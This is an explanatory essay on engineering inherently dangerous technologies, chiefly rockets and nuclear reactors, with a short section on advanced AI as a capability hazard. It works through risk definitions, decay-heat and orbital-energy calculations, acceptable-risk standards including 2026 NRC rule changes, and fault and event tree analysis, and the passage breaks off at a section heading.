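# Can inherently dangerous technologies be engineered to an acceptable level of safety?

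## What makes a technology inherently dangerous?

An inherently dangerous technology depends on the same property that makes it dangerous. A rocket reaches space by burning a very large store of propellant in a few minutes. A nuclear reactor makes electricity from the heat its fuel gives off, and the fuel keeps giving off heat after the operators shut the reactor down. Airliners and chemical plants are also inherently dangerous, and highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) may be too, though the term needs some care when applied to AI. Engineers have run such technologies for decades, some with excellent records and some with disasters. They have developed methods for estimating the chance of an accident, designing barriers and backups, and running the organizations in charge. The question is whether those methods can reduce the danger to a level that people have good reason to accept.

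In April 2026, NASA launched four astronauts towards the Moon. *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Asa Stahl, 2026) describes the rocket's ascent as a controlled explosion lasting eight minutes. Paul Sean Hill, a former NASA director of mission operations who chaired an independent review of the spacecraft's heat shield, told Stahl that anyone who calls such a flight safe does not understand the risks. He also said that NASA would fly it at least as safely as it had ever flown anything. Both statements can be true because the first is mostly about the hazard and the second is about the risk.

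### Hazard and risk

The US Department of Energy's *Hazard* entry, which takes its definition from federal nuclear safety rules, defines a hazard as any material, energy source or operation that could hurt people or damage a facility or the environment, "without regard to the likelihood or credibility of accident scenarios". Two reactors of the same size therefore present the same hazard, even if one is much better guarded.

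Risk is the probability of a harmful event taken together with how bad it would be. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, accordingly computes both the probability and the consequences of each way a system might fail. The standard formal version comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who define risk as a set of triplets: what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. Their everyday illustration is an ocean. It is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. They also write the idea as a rough equation:

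risk = hazard / safeguards

Nobody would calculate with this, but it shows that more safeguards make the risk smaller, while only removing the hazard would make it zero. How small the risk must be to be acceptable is partly a matter of values.

Some engineers define hazards differently. Nancy Leveson's *Safety-III* defines them as states of a system that can lead to losses. By this definition, a full propellant tank is not yet a hazard, but propellant leaking towards a flame is. Designers can use this definition to identify conditions to prevent. The Department of Energy's definition is better for asking whether a technology is *inherently* dangerous, because it refers to what is still there when every safeguard is working.

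A technology is inherently dangerous if it cannot do its job without the property that makes it dangerous. Many hazards are incidental by this test. Lead paint on a toy is incidental because the manufacturer can use other paint. Hydrogen's flammability in an airship is also incidental, though less obviously, because the airship only needs a light gas and helium lifts nearly as well. A rocket, however, is inherently dangerous because it cannot fly without propellant that releases energy. The practical consequence, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), is that an organization that simply put safety first would never launch a spacecraft, fly an aircraft or generate electricity.

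Whether a danger is inherent depends on how broadly one describes the job, though. Generating electricity by fission always creates fission products, but a wind turbine generates electricity without them. Likewise, a probe can photograph the Moon with nobody on board. A danger is therefore inherent to a chosen way of doing something, and people can still ask whether to choose that way at all.

### Two worked examples: orbital speed and decay heat

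A spacecraft stays in low orbit only because it is moving sideways at about 7.8 kilometers per second. The kinetic energy of each kilogram is half the square of its speed:

½ × (7,800 m/s)² ≈ 30 million joules, or 30 megajoules (MJ)

A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 MJ when it explodes, so each kilogram in orbit carries roughly seven times as much energy. A ten-tonne capsule carries about 300,000 MJ, equivalent to about 70 tonnes of TNT. The rocket has to supply all of this energy on the way up, plus a good deal more because much of the propellant's energy goes into the exhaust. The capsule then has to get rid of its 300,000 MJ on the way down. No design can avoid this energy requirement. A higher orbit is slower, but reaching it takes more energy in total.

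The TNT comparison covers only the amount of energy. An explosive releases its energy almost at once, while a returning capsule sheds its energy over minutes, mostly by heating the air around it. Most of the engineering goes into controlling that release. Stahl says that Orion, the Artemis capsule, returns from the Moon at about 40,000 kilometers per hour, or 11 kilometers per second. Energy grows with the square of speed, so this is about 62 MJ per kilogram, twice the orbital figure. On an earlier uncrewed flight, chunks of Orion's heat shield broke off during re-entry. NASA's engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the shield until it cracked. They could not reduce the energy the capsule brought back from the Moon, so for the crewed flight they changed how it was released. They kept the same type of shield and chose a steeper path through the atmosphere to avoid the pattern of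 heating that had caused the cracks.

The difficulty with a nuclear reactor is that it keeps producing heat after it is shut down. When a uranium nucleus splits, it leaves two smaller nuclei called fission products, many of which are unstable and release heat as they decay. Control rods stop the splitting, but the fission products already in the fuel stay radioactive and keep producing heat whatever the operators do, as the nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) explains. He puts this decay heat at 6–7% of full power immediately after shutdown. *Nuclear physics and reactor safety* (2001), from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), gives a similar figure of about 6% for the fuel in its example, with 94% of that heat coming from the fission products.

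Small percentages of a very large number are still large. Take a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat at full power, which is a normal size for a big power station:

| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Heat still produced |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 6–7% | 180–210 MW |
| One hour | about 2% | about 60 MW |
| One day | about 0.5% | about 15 MW |

The one-hour figure comes from Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, which gives a rounder and more cautious 1% for the first day, or 30 MW here. Even the lower figure of 15 MW would boil away about 24 tonnes of water an hour. Without enough cooling, the core heats up until the fuel melts, according to Nuclear Power Training's *Calculation Of Decay Heat*. The heat declines slowly after the first day, so it still matters weeks and months later.

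A nuclear reactor can still be dangerous after it shuts down. A parked car with its engine off needs no further attention, but even when a reactor shuts down perfectly, with every control rod in place, its fuel must still be cooled. The need for cooling is greatest in the first hours, when whatever forced the shutdown may also have damaged the pumps or their power supply.

### Accidents as unwanted releases of energy

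Speeding capsules and hot fuel fit a general account of injury that public health researchers worked out in the mid-twentieth century. Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues (2011) recount in *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care* that many health officials had until then thought of accidents as random events outside the scope of science. In the 1940s Hugh De Haven studied people who had fallen 50 to 150 feet without serious injury, and found that injury depended on the type of force and how it was spread across the body. Around 1960 the experimental psychologist James Gibson drew the general conclusion that only some form of energy exchange can injure a living thing. The energy may be kinetic, thermal, chemical, electrical or radiant.

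*Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) explains that William Haddon, the physician who developed Gibson's idea, understood damage to occur when energy reaches the body in quantities *or at rates* that it cannot withstand. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* gives the example of John Stapp, who went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, an average deceleration of about twenty times gravity. He was properly strapped in and suffered no permanent injury.

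If energy is what injures people, then prevention means managing energy, and Haddon set out ten strategies for doing so in a 1973 paper. *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* lists them all, from eliminating the hazard to rehabilitating the injured. Those that come before any injury fall into four broad groups, apart from making people themselves harder to hurt. Applied to the two examples, they look like this:

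| Strategy | Crewed rocket | Power reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the hazard | Lift less mass, so load less propellant | Build a smaller core, which holds fewer fission products |
| Prevent its release | Keep fuel and oxidizer apart until they reach the engine | Control the chain reaction and keep coolant flowing |
| Contain it or slow it down | Spread re-entry heating over time, behind a heat shield | Surround the fuel with strong, sealed barriers |
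| Move people away | Clear the area around the pad and launch over the sea | Build away from cities and plan for evacuation |

Haddon's examples of moving people away from a hazard ranged from sidewalks to the evacuation of the Bikini islanders before nuclear tests. At a crewed rocket launch, distance protects spectators very well, but it protects the crew, who sit on top of the propellant by design, only if the vehicle can carry them away when it fails.

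When a technology's function requires the hazard, the top row offers the fewest options. Designers can reduce the energy but not remove it, so they must rely mostly on the measures in the rows below. There is some dispute over how much they can still reduce the hazard itself. Runyan and Baker stress that Haddon's first strategy, never gathering the energy, should make people question hazards they assume to be inevitable, and Dulac and colleagues rank eliminating hazards well above adding protective equipment. Later reactor designs have tried to follow that advice through inherent safety, which removes part of a hazard, and passive safety, which relies on effects such as gravity and convection.

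The record of the motor car suggests that managing energy can prevent many deaths even when the hazard remains. A moving car has kinetic energy, and seat belts, padded dashboards and crush zones change how that energy reaches the people inside without reducing it. Sleet and colleagues cite an estimate that US federal vehicle standards based on Haddon's approach saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. The number is less precise than it looks because it depends on a guess about how many people would have died without the standards, but the effect is still large. However, engineers can learn from car crashes every day, while builders of reactors and Moon rockets do not have such frequent failures to study.

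### Defense in depth

No single safeguard is perfect, so designers place several different ones in the path of an accident. This is called defense in depth, and the standard example is the set of barriers between a reactor's fission products and the public. In the common water-cooled designs, the fuel is a ceramic pellet that holds most of the fission products. A sealed metal tube, the cladding, encloses the pellets. The tubes sit inside a thick steel vessel that, together with its piping, forms a closed circuit for the cooling water, and a containment building of concrete and steel surrounds that circuit. Distance and evacuation plans add protection outside the building. Each layer can stop a release that got through the one before. Redundancy, by contrast, means providing more than one component able to do the same job, like the four identical flight computers that Stahl describes on Orion.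 The layers provide their combined protection only if one cause cannot defeat several of them together. Decay heat is such a cause, because fuel that gets hot enough melts along with its cladding and then threatens the vessel.

### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Leveson has argued for most of her career that a system is not necessarily safe just because its pumps, valves and barriers never fail. Reliability is the probability that a thing does what its specification requires, whereas safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. In a column in Communications of the ACM, she compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing the same gun in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is more dangerous in the mall. Similarly, a chemical plant can meet its production target every day while poisoning the river beside it.

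Her point matters most where many parts interact. The software that tracked the Ariane 4 rocket's position and motion was perfectly safe there, she says, but reusing it in the Ariane 5 led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she says that accidents increasingly come from unsafe interactions among components that each met their requirements. If so, better components will prevent only some accidents. She bases the claim on having read hundreds of accident reports, which is extensive experience but not a count that others can check.

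Leveson allows that the distinction between reliability and safety narrows for a system whose only goal is safety. A reactor's emergency cooling system exists only to remove decay heat, so its reliability is a fair part of the reactor's safety. Even then, the specification must be right, because a pump that delivers exactly the required flow does not help if the requirement was too low.

### Where advanced AI fits

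Advanced AI can cause harm without storing dangerous energy. Leveson writes in her column that software "does not release energy; it simply releases bits", and that it can contribute to physical harm only through something physical, such as a valve or a weapon. She was writing about software that controls machines. An AI system that can do a wide range of skilled work can also cause harm through other computers or through people who act on its output, and some of that harm, such as theft or fraud, involves no physical injury.

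An advanced AI system is hazardous because of its capability. An engineer can use its ability to find weaknesses in a bank's software to repair them, and a thief can use the same ability to break in. Removing that ability would make the system harmless in this respect, but also useless for the repair. Capability therefore passes the same test as rocket propellant, and in this sense advanced AI is an inherently dangerous technology.

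Injury researchers had already extended the energy view to cases that don't fit it neatly. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* treats poisoning and drowning as analogous to energy damage. Haddon's groups of strategies apply to AI fairly easily. Developers can build a less capable system, restrict what it will do and for whom, run it on computers with no outside connection, or keep it away from places such as power grids where a mistake would do great harm.

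The first problem with the comparison is measurement. A capsule's kinetic energy per kilogram is half the square of its speed, so engineers can calculate it before building the capsule. No such formula gives an AI system's capabilities in advance. Developers have to test for them, and they can discover only what they think to try.

Capability also persists in a way that energy does not. A reactor's decay heat falls on a known schedule and a rocket's propellant is used up, but a computer program does not become less capable over time, and anyone who has a copy can make more. Distance protects a town from a launch pad but does very little against a program that can travel over a network. Software is easier to make safe in one respect, because a computer does no further work once it is switched off, whereas reactor fuel stays hot after shutdown. That advantage lasts only as long as someone can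 find and switch off every copy.

People who want to misuse an AI system also look for weak spots in its safeguards, which steam pressing on a containment wall does not do. A system that plans its own steps towards a goal may reach that goal by a route its designers never considered. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from the history of similar pumps, but it is much less clear what history they could use for a safeguard that somebody is actively trying to get past.

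Leveson holds that nobody can establish the safety of software in isolation from the thing it controls. The Ariane case supports her view, since software that worked on one rocket failed on another. A general-purpose AI system goes into many more settings, including hospitals, banks, laboratories and whatever else its users connect it to, and its developers cannot list them all before release.

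## How safe is safe enough, and who decides?

A risk is acceptable when the people entitled to decide are willing to allow it, given the benefits and the alternatives. Engineers can estimate how large a risk is, but they cannot determine from those estimates who is entitled to decide or how much risk to allow. Regulators have still had to write numbers into their rules, and they have chosen those numbers in quite different ways.

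### What people already put up with

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed inferring how much risk people accept from their behavior. His article in Science, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, assumes that society has found, by trial and error, a roughly satisfactory balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. He measured each activity's risk in deaths per hour of exposure and its benefit in dollars, based on what people spent on it or what it added to their incomes.

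Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary ones such as electricity supply. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He suggested that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease, about one in a million per hour.

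However, people sometimes put up with risks they would not agree to. Workers who do not know that a dust causes cancer reveal no preference about cancer by breathing it. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reworked Starr's figures in 1975 and found that the relation between risk and benefit depended heavily on the assumptions behind it. The factor of 1,000 therefore suggests that consent matters a great deal, but it is a poor conversion factor.

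For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies and say how safe each should be. The respondents thought most of the risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already struck a balance. They did tolerate more risk from voluntary activities, but also from familiar and controllable ones. The sample was small and not typical of the country, so the finding counts against Starr's assumption but doesn't provide another number for acceptable risk.

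In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and several of the same colleagues went further, arguing that people choose among options, each with some risk as well as costs and benefits, rather than accepting a risk by itself. Suppose a town accepts a power plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year because it has no other source of electricity. A supplier then offers an equally good plant, at nearly the same price, with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The original plant is no longer acceptable, although nothing about it has changed.

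This reasoning seems right, but it is awkward for engineers, who must choose wall thicknesses and pump sizes before anyone can compare finished designs. A company applying for a license also needs to know in advance what will pass. A numerical target meets that need, as long as someone revisits it when the options change.

### A limit and a duty to do better

Britain combined numerical limits with a duty to keep looking for safer options. The duty goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may decline to act only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Safety engineers call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

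The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, put numbers on tolerable risk in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988) and later extended them to other industries. The highest tolerable chance of death is about 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. Below about 1 in a million a year, the regulator usually asks for no further reduction. Between these levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next step would be grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. The regulator chose the word "tolerable" to mean that people live with a risk for the sake of a benefit and expect someone to keep it under review.

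Take a plant that exposes each of 1,000 neighbors to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year, and a safety valve that would halve this for 40 years:

1,000 people × 0.000005 a year × 40 years = 0.2 deaths prevented

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the valve is worth £400,000 and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test at a price of £1 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means three times the benefit, the operator must pay up to £1.2 million and so must fit the valve. The law does not set this multiple, so much depends on the inspector's judgment and on cost figures that the operator usually supplies.

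### The targets in numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, adopted its safety goals in 1986. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living within a mile already face, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer for people within ten miles. NRC staff mostly use a simpler measure, core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year of reactor operation that seriously damage the fuel.

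Regulators in the United States and Europe require any catastrophic failure condition in an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret in their guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from the record of older airliners, which had a serious accident about once per million hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's own systems, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators took that rate as the limit, assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and divided the limit equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

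NASA sets thresholds for loss-of-crew probability, the chance that a mission kills its crew. Its Inspector General discussed the thresholds for the Artemis Moon landings in a March 2026 report on the lunar landers. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives them as 1 in 40 for lunar operations and 1 in 30 from launch to splashdown, and calls them an "established loss-of-crew threshold". Wall (2026), in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, presents the same figures as the Inspector General's estimates of the risk. They are better read as thresholds, since Wall uses that word a paragraph later, and the report uses it in a sentence he quotes about the Shuttle. A threshold is the most risk that NASA intends to accept, so the actual landers could turn out safer or more dangerous than these figures.

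| Target | Number | Unit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC goal, accidental death | about 5 in 10 million | per year, for an average person within a mile | Death soon after a reactor accident |
| NRC goal, cancer | about 2 in 1 million | per year, for an average person within ten miles | Death from cancer caused by the plant |
| Core damage frequency | 1 in 10,000 | per reactor-year | Serious fuel damage, even if nobody is hurt |
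| Airliner systems | 1 in 1 billion | per flight hour, for each failure condition | A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft |
| NASA commercial crew | 1 in 200 | per 210-day mission | Loss of the crew |
| Artemis, lunar operations | 1 in 40 | per mission | Loss of the crew |
| Artemis, launch to splashdown | 1 in 30 | per mission | Loss of the crew |

The Inspector General also compared Artemis with earlier programs. Apollo crews faced a 1 in 10 risk of death. Estimates for the Shuttle vary. Spaceflight Now gives an actual risk of 1 in 70, which is consistent with the loss of two crews in 135 flights. According to Wall, Shuttle managers believed the risk was 1 in 100 and learned years later that it had been closer to 1 in 10 on the early flights. The comparison is therefore between a limit for future landings and a mix of accident records and estimates made in hindsight.

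The targets in the table are not directly comparable because they count different events over different amounts of exposure. As printed, the commercial crew and airliner figures differ by a factor of five million. But a 210-day mission lasts 5,040 hours, so a threshold of 1 in 200 per mission is about one in a million per hour. The airliner allowance for all failure conditions together is one in 10 million per hour, which makes the crew threshold only about ten times looser per hour.

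That comparison makes spaceflight look safer than it is, because most of the 5,040 hours pass while the capsule is docked at the space station, whereas the two Shuttle crews who died were lost during launch or re-entry. If we count journeys instead, the airliner allowance permits a risk of about 1 in 1.25 million for an eight-hour flight, and the crew threshold is some 6,000 times looser. The airliner figure also leaves out weather and pilot error, while the crew figure is meant to cover all causes.

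The risk of an accident also depends on the number of reactors. If 100 reactors each just met the core damage target, the country could expect one core damage accident per century. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* describes a US policy of expanding nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. If reactors stayed the same size and each just met the same target, the expected interval between accidents would fall to 25 years.

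### Consent, benefit and the lack of alternatives

An astronaut who flies one lunar landing at the 1 in 30 threshold takes as much risk of death as the NRC's accident goal allows a reactor's neighbor over about 67,000 years. The usual justification is that the astronaut volunteered. Astronauts train for years, know the vehicle well and can withdraw, while a family near a reactor can escape the risk only by moving.

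Astronauts cannot meaningfully consent to a risk without good information about it. Before the Artemis II flight, Lori Glaze, a senior NASA official, told reporters that she would not put a number on the danger. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, was unsure what NASA's own loss-of-crew figures meant, Wall reports. Early Shuttle crews agreed to fly when managers had the odds wrong by a factor of ten. Some risks are clear enough to consent to. *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, from the NASA Office of Inspector General, states that NASA could not rescue a crew stranded on the Moon. But an astronaut who accepts the dangers of a landing has not agreed to a defect that NASA could have repaired cheaply.

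Radiation workers consent to risk less freely than astronauts but more freely than people who live near a hazard. They choose their jobs, but they also need the wage. The NRC limits a worker to 5 rem a year, 50 times the 0.1 rem limit for a member of the public. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological harm. Americans receive about 0.62 rem a year from natural and medical sources.) Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, worries that employers might reward workers for taking higher doses. Such rewards would make workers' consent harder to trust.

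A risk is easiest to justify when the people who bear it also receive the benefit. NRC chairman Ho Nieh defends looser reactor rules by pointing to data centers' and industry's urgent demand for electricity, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Those customers may be hundreds of miles from the plant. People who live near the plant may gain jobs and tax revenue, but a large total benefit does not show that they receive a fair share.

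A lack of alternatives can be a strong reason to accept a risk, if there really are none. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *Electricity Generation and Health* (2007) that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, against fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. Replacing a reactor with coal power would therefore cause more deaths, but replacing it with wind power probably would not. Fischhoff's argument implies that whoever lists the options has a good deal of control over the answer. The list should also include delay. NASA's revised Artemis plan of February 2026 added a test mission in Earth orbit before the first landing, and uncrewed landers will attempt the descent before any crew does.

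### Rare disasters and everyday harm

Suppose one plant kills one person every year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000. The expected number of deaths is one a year for both. If every life counts equally, there seems to be no reason to prefer either plant. A society that pays extra to avoid the large accident will have less to spend on preventing small ones, and on average more people will die.

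There are good reasons to resist this conclusion. A town that loses 10,000 people at once also loses its employers, its hospital staff and many of those who would have rebuilt it, so the harm grows faster than the number of deaths. The probability of a rare disaster is also harder to check. If the first plant's owners have underestimated its death rate tenfold, they will find out within a year or two. The second plant's owners could put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, and run the plant for its whole life without learning of the mistake.

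Regulators have disagreed about how much extra weight to give a large disaster. Dutch planners set a guideline that an accident killing ten people should happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one killing 100 at most once in 10 million years. Under this guideline, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The British regulator was less strict, and treated an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance of happening exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year.

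Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in 1984 that no formula based on deaths alone would be adequate, because an accident also changes what people believe about a technology. The Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979 killed nobody directly but did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, more than 100,000 people left their homes, while radiation killed few people, if any. The NRC's health goals are based on deaths among people near the plant, so they would reflect very little of that harm.

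Accepting a risk of disaster in exchange for savings is defensible when society could recover and there is good evidence for the disaster's probability. The case is much weaker when the probability is largely a guess, and it fails when recovery is impossible, because nobody would be left to benefit from the savings. Proposed risk thresholds for advanced AI face both problems.

### The American standard in 2026

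For about 50 years, the NRC has limited radiation doses and also required that they be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which is very similar to the British rule. It is now removing the ALARA requirement.

The change began with Part 53, an optional licensing route for new reactors that the NRC affirmed as a final rule on March 25, 2026. The draft would have required operators to keep public doses from radioactive releases as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that the final version requires only a program to control and monitor releases, and the NRC said its general radiation standards were sufficient for the rest. Those standards still contained ALARA in March, but in July the NRC proposed removing it from them too.

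Part 53 also shifts the job of proposing a safety target to applicants, who suggest their own risk measures and objectives and then show that their design meets them. They rely heavily on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident sequences, estimates the probability of each and adds up the probabilities. The NRC still has to approve the result.

The July proposals are not final. Comments on the radiation rule closed on August 31, and Texas Public Radio reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. A companion proposal would overhaul much of reactor licensing and save as much as $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

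The radiation proposal keeps the annual limits of 5 rem and 0.1 rem but changes the requirements for doses below them. Its "graded approach" would require specific measures at set doses, such as training above 0.1 rem a year and individual monitoring above 0.5 rem. Nieh's statement that the dose limits remain unchanged is accurate but incomplete, because a worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if the five-year average stayed below it. The separate constraint on radioactive releases would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year. By the NRC's figures, this would raise the risk of a fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 per 100 people.

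Supporters say ALARA has no stopping point in practice. Nieh compares it to a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that the principle was a fair idea, but people disagree about what is reasonable and companies had to take ever stricter measures. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory went further, recommending a public limit five times higher after finding that studies have generally shown no statistically significant harm below 10 rem delivered slowly, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025).

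Failing to detect a small increase in cancer does not prove that there is none, particularly when about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point anyway. Nuclear News reports that two very large studies of radiation workers have so far supported a linear relation between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to consider fixed limits, but the NRC decided to keep the linear no-threshold model, in which every dose adds risk in proportion to its size. It concluded that the evidence did not support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026).

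Critics object most to keeping the model while dropping the duty. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, argues that the rule would expose people to more radiation just to save the industry money. The NRC's own numbers partly support his objection. Its figures for releases imply roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of fatal cancer per rem, so a worker who received the full 5 rem would take on a risk of about 1 in 400 for each year of work, well above Britain's limit of 1 in 1,000. Few workers come near 5 rem, but that is partly because employers have had to keep doses down.

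The savings are also modest. The NRC expects that it, the industry and state regulators will together save about $10.5 million a year. The proposal gives $5,200 as an example of a reasonable price for avoiding one person-rem, or one rem received by one person (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). At that price, about 2,000 extra person-rem a year, or roughly one additional cancer death, would cancel the savings. Nobody knows whether doses will rise that much. Nieh expects little change at existing plants and says designers of small new reactors will benefit most.

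Supporters reasonably complain that the duty is ambiguous, but it can be clarified without being removed. In 2021, when the NRC rejected petitions to abolish ALARA, it said that compliance meant taking reasonable measures, not reaching the lowest possible dose. With a published price per person-rem, designers would know when to stop reducing doses, and operators would still have to look for cheap reductions. Under the proposal, operators could use the same price to justify not reducing a dose.

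The same executive order is changing how the NRC's decisions can be questioned. A final rule published on November 3, 2026 sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, but the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that it doesn't change the test for who may bring a challenge. Two weeks later the NRC issued a rule that narrows the work of its independent safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee would no longer be able to recommend new rules and receive an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). That rule takes effect on February 1, 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections first.

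The agency has also lost experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency's most senior people were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Under Part 53, the remaining staff must judge safety targets that applicants have written for themselves, which takes more expertise than checking a design against a fixed number.

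## How do engineers estimate the chance of an accident that has not happened?

A regulator can require that a reactor suffer serious fuel damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, but nobody can run a reactor for 10,000 years to check. By 1975, large water-cooled reactors, the standard commercial type in the United States, had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in n. For 200 reactor-years, that means below about 1 in 67 a year, which is 150 times the target rate. To support a lower estimate, engineers have to break the accident into steps, each common enough to have its own record.

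### Tracing a failure forwards and backwards

In failure modes and effects analysis, an engineer lists the ways each part can fail (a valve might stick open, stick shut or leak) and works out the worst effect of each failure. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes how NASA did this for all of the Space Shuttle's flight hardware. NASA classed a part as Criticality 1 if its failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, or as Criticality 1R if the Shuttle carried a backup for such a part. These parts and some less critical ones made up the Critical Items List. NASA policy forbade flying with items on the list, so managers had to sign a waiver for each one, with a written rationale for keeping it.

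The analysis is thorough about single parts, but it follows each failure only within its own subsystem. It also gives no probabilities.

A fault tree runs the other way. The engineer starts with an unwanted event, asks what could cause it, then asks what could cause each cause, and stops at parts whose failure rates are known. Suppose a reactor has two emergency diesel generators. Emergency power fails if the first generator *and* the second fail separately, *or* if something such as contaminated fuel stops both. If each generator fails 3 times in 100, and the shared cause occurs 1 time in 10,000, then:

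(0.03 × 0.03) + 0.0001 = 0.001

The engineer multiplies the probabilities of two events if both must happen, and adds them if either is enough. Adding introduces a small error, which is negligible when the probabilities are small. Multiplying assumes that one generator's failure does not make the other's more likely. Errors in the estimates can also grow as the engineer combines them up the tree. If each generator fails 9 times in 100, three times the assumed rate, emergency power fails about eight times as often as calculated.

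An event tree follows an accident forward in time from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. Probabilistic risk assessment combines event trees, which lay out the possible sequences, with fault trees, which give the probability at each branch. The fault trees' inputs come from the failure records of pumps, valves and generators. Analysts add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in the same harm. The result is Kaplan and Garrick's set of triplets with the numbers filled in.

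### A power cut, worked through

In an example with illustrative figures, a reactor loses its outside electricity supply 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. The control rods stop the chain reaction, but the fuel still gives off decay heat, and the cooling pumps need power to remove it. Emergency power fails 1 time in 1,000, as in the fault tree above. When it fails, the fuel can still be saved if somebody restores power before the core overheats, but 1 time in 10 nobody does.

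| After outside power is lost | Calculation | Times per reactor-year | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power works | 0.02 × 0.999 | 0.01998 | Cooled |
| Emergency power fails, supply restored in time | 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.9 | 0.000018 | Cooled |
| Emergency power fails, supply not restored in time | 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.000002 | Damaged |

The frequency in the last row is 2 in a million per reactor-year, or once in 500,000 years of operation. No reactor has run for that long, but a utility can count power cuts and test a generator every month. The sequence accounts for 2% of the core damage target of 1 in 10,000, so 50 sequences of this size would together reach the target.

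Because the analyst multiplies the three numbers, a tenfold error in any of them makes a tenfold error in the result. If emergency power really fails 1 time in 100, the result becomes 20 in a million, which is still within the target. But suppose a severe storm causes the power cut and also blocks the roads, so repair crews cannot restore power in time. The third number is then 1 instead of 1 in 10. With both changes, the result is 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice the target from this sequence alone.

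Each probability in an event tree therefore has to be conditional on everything that has already gone wrong. Records from normal operation can be a poor guide to these probabilities.

### The Reactor Safety Study

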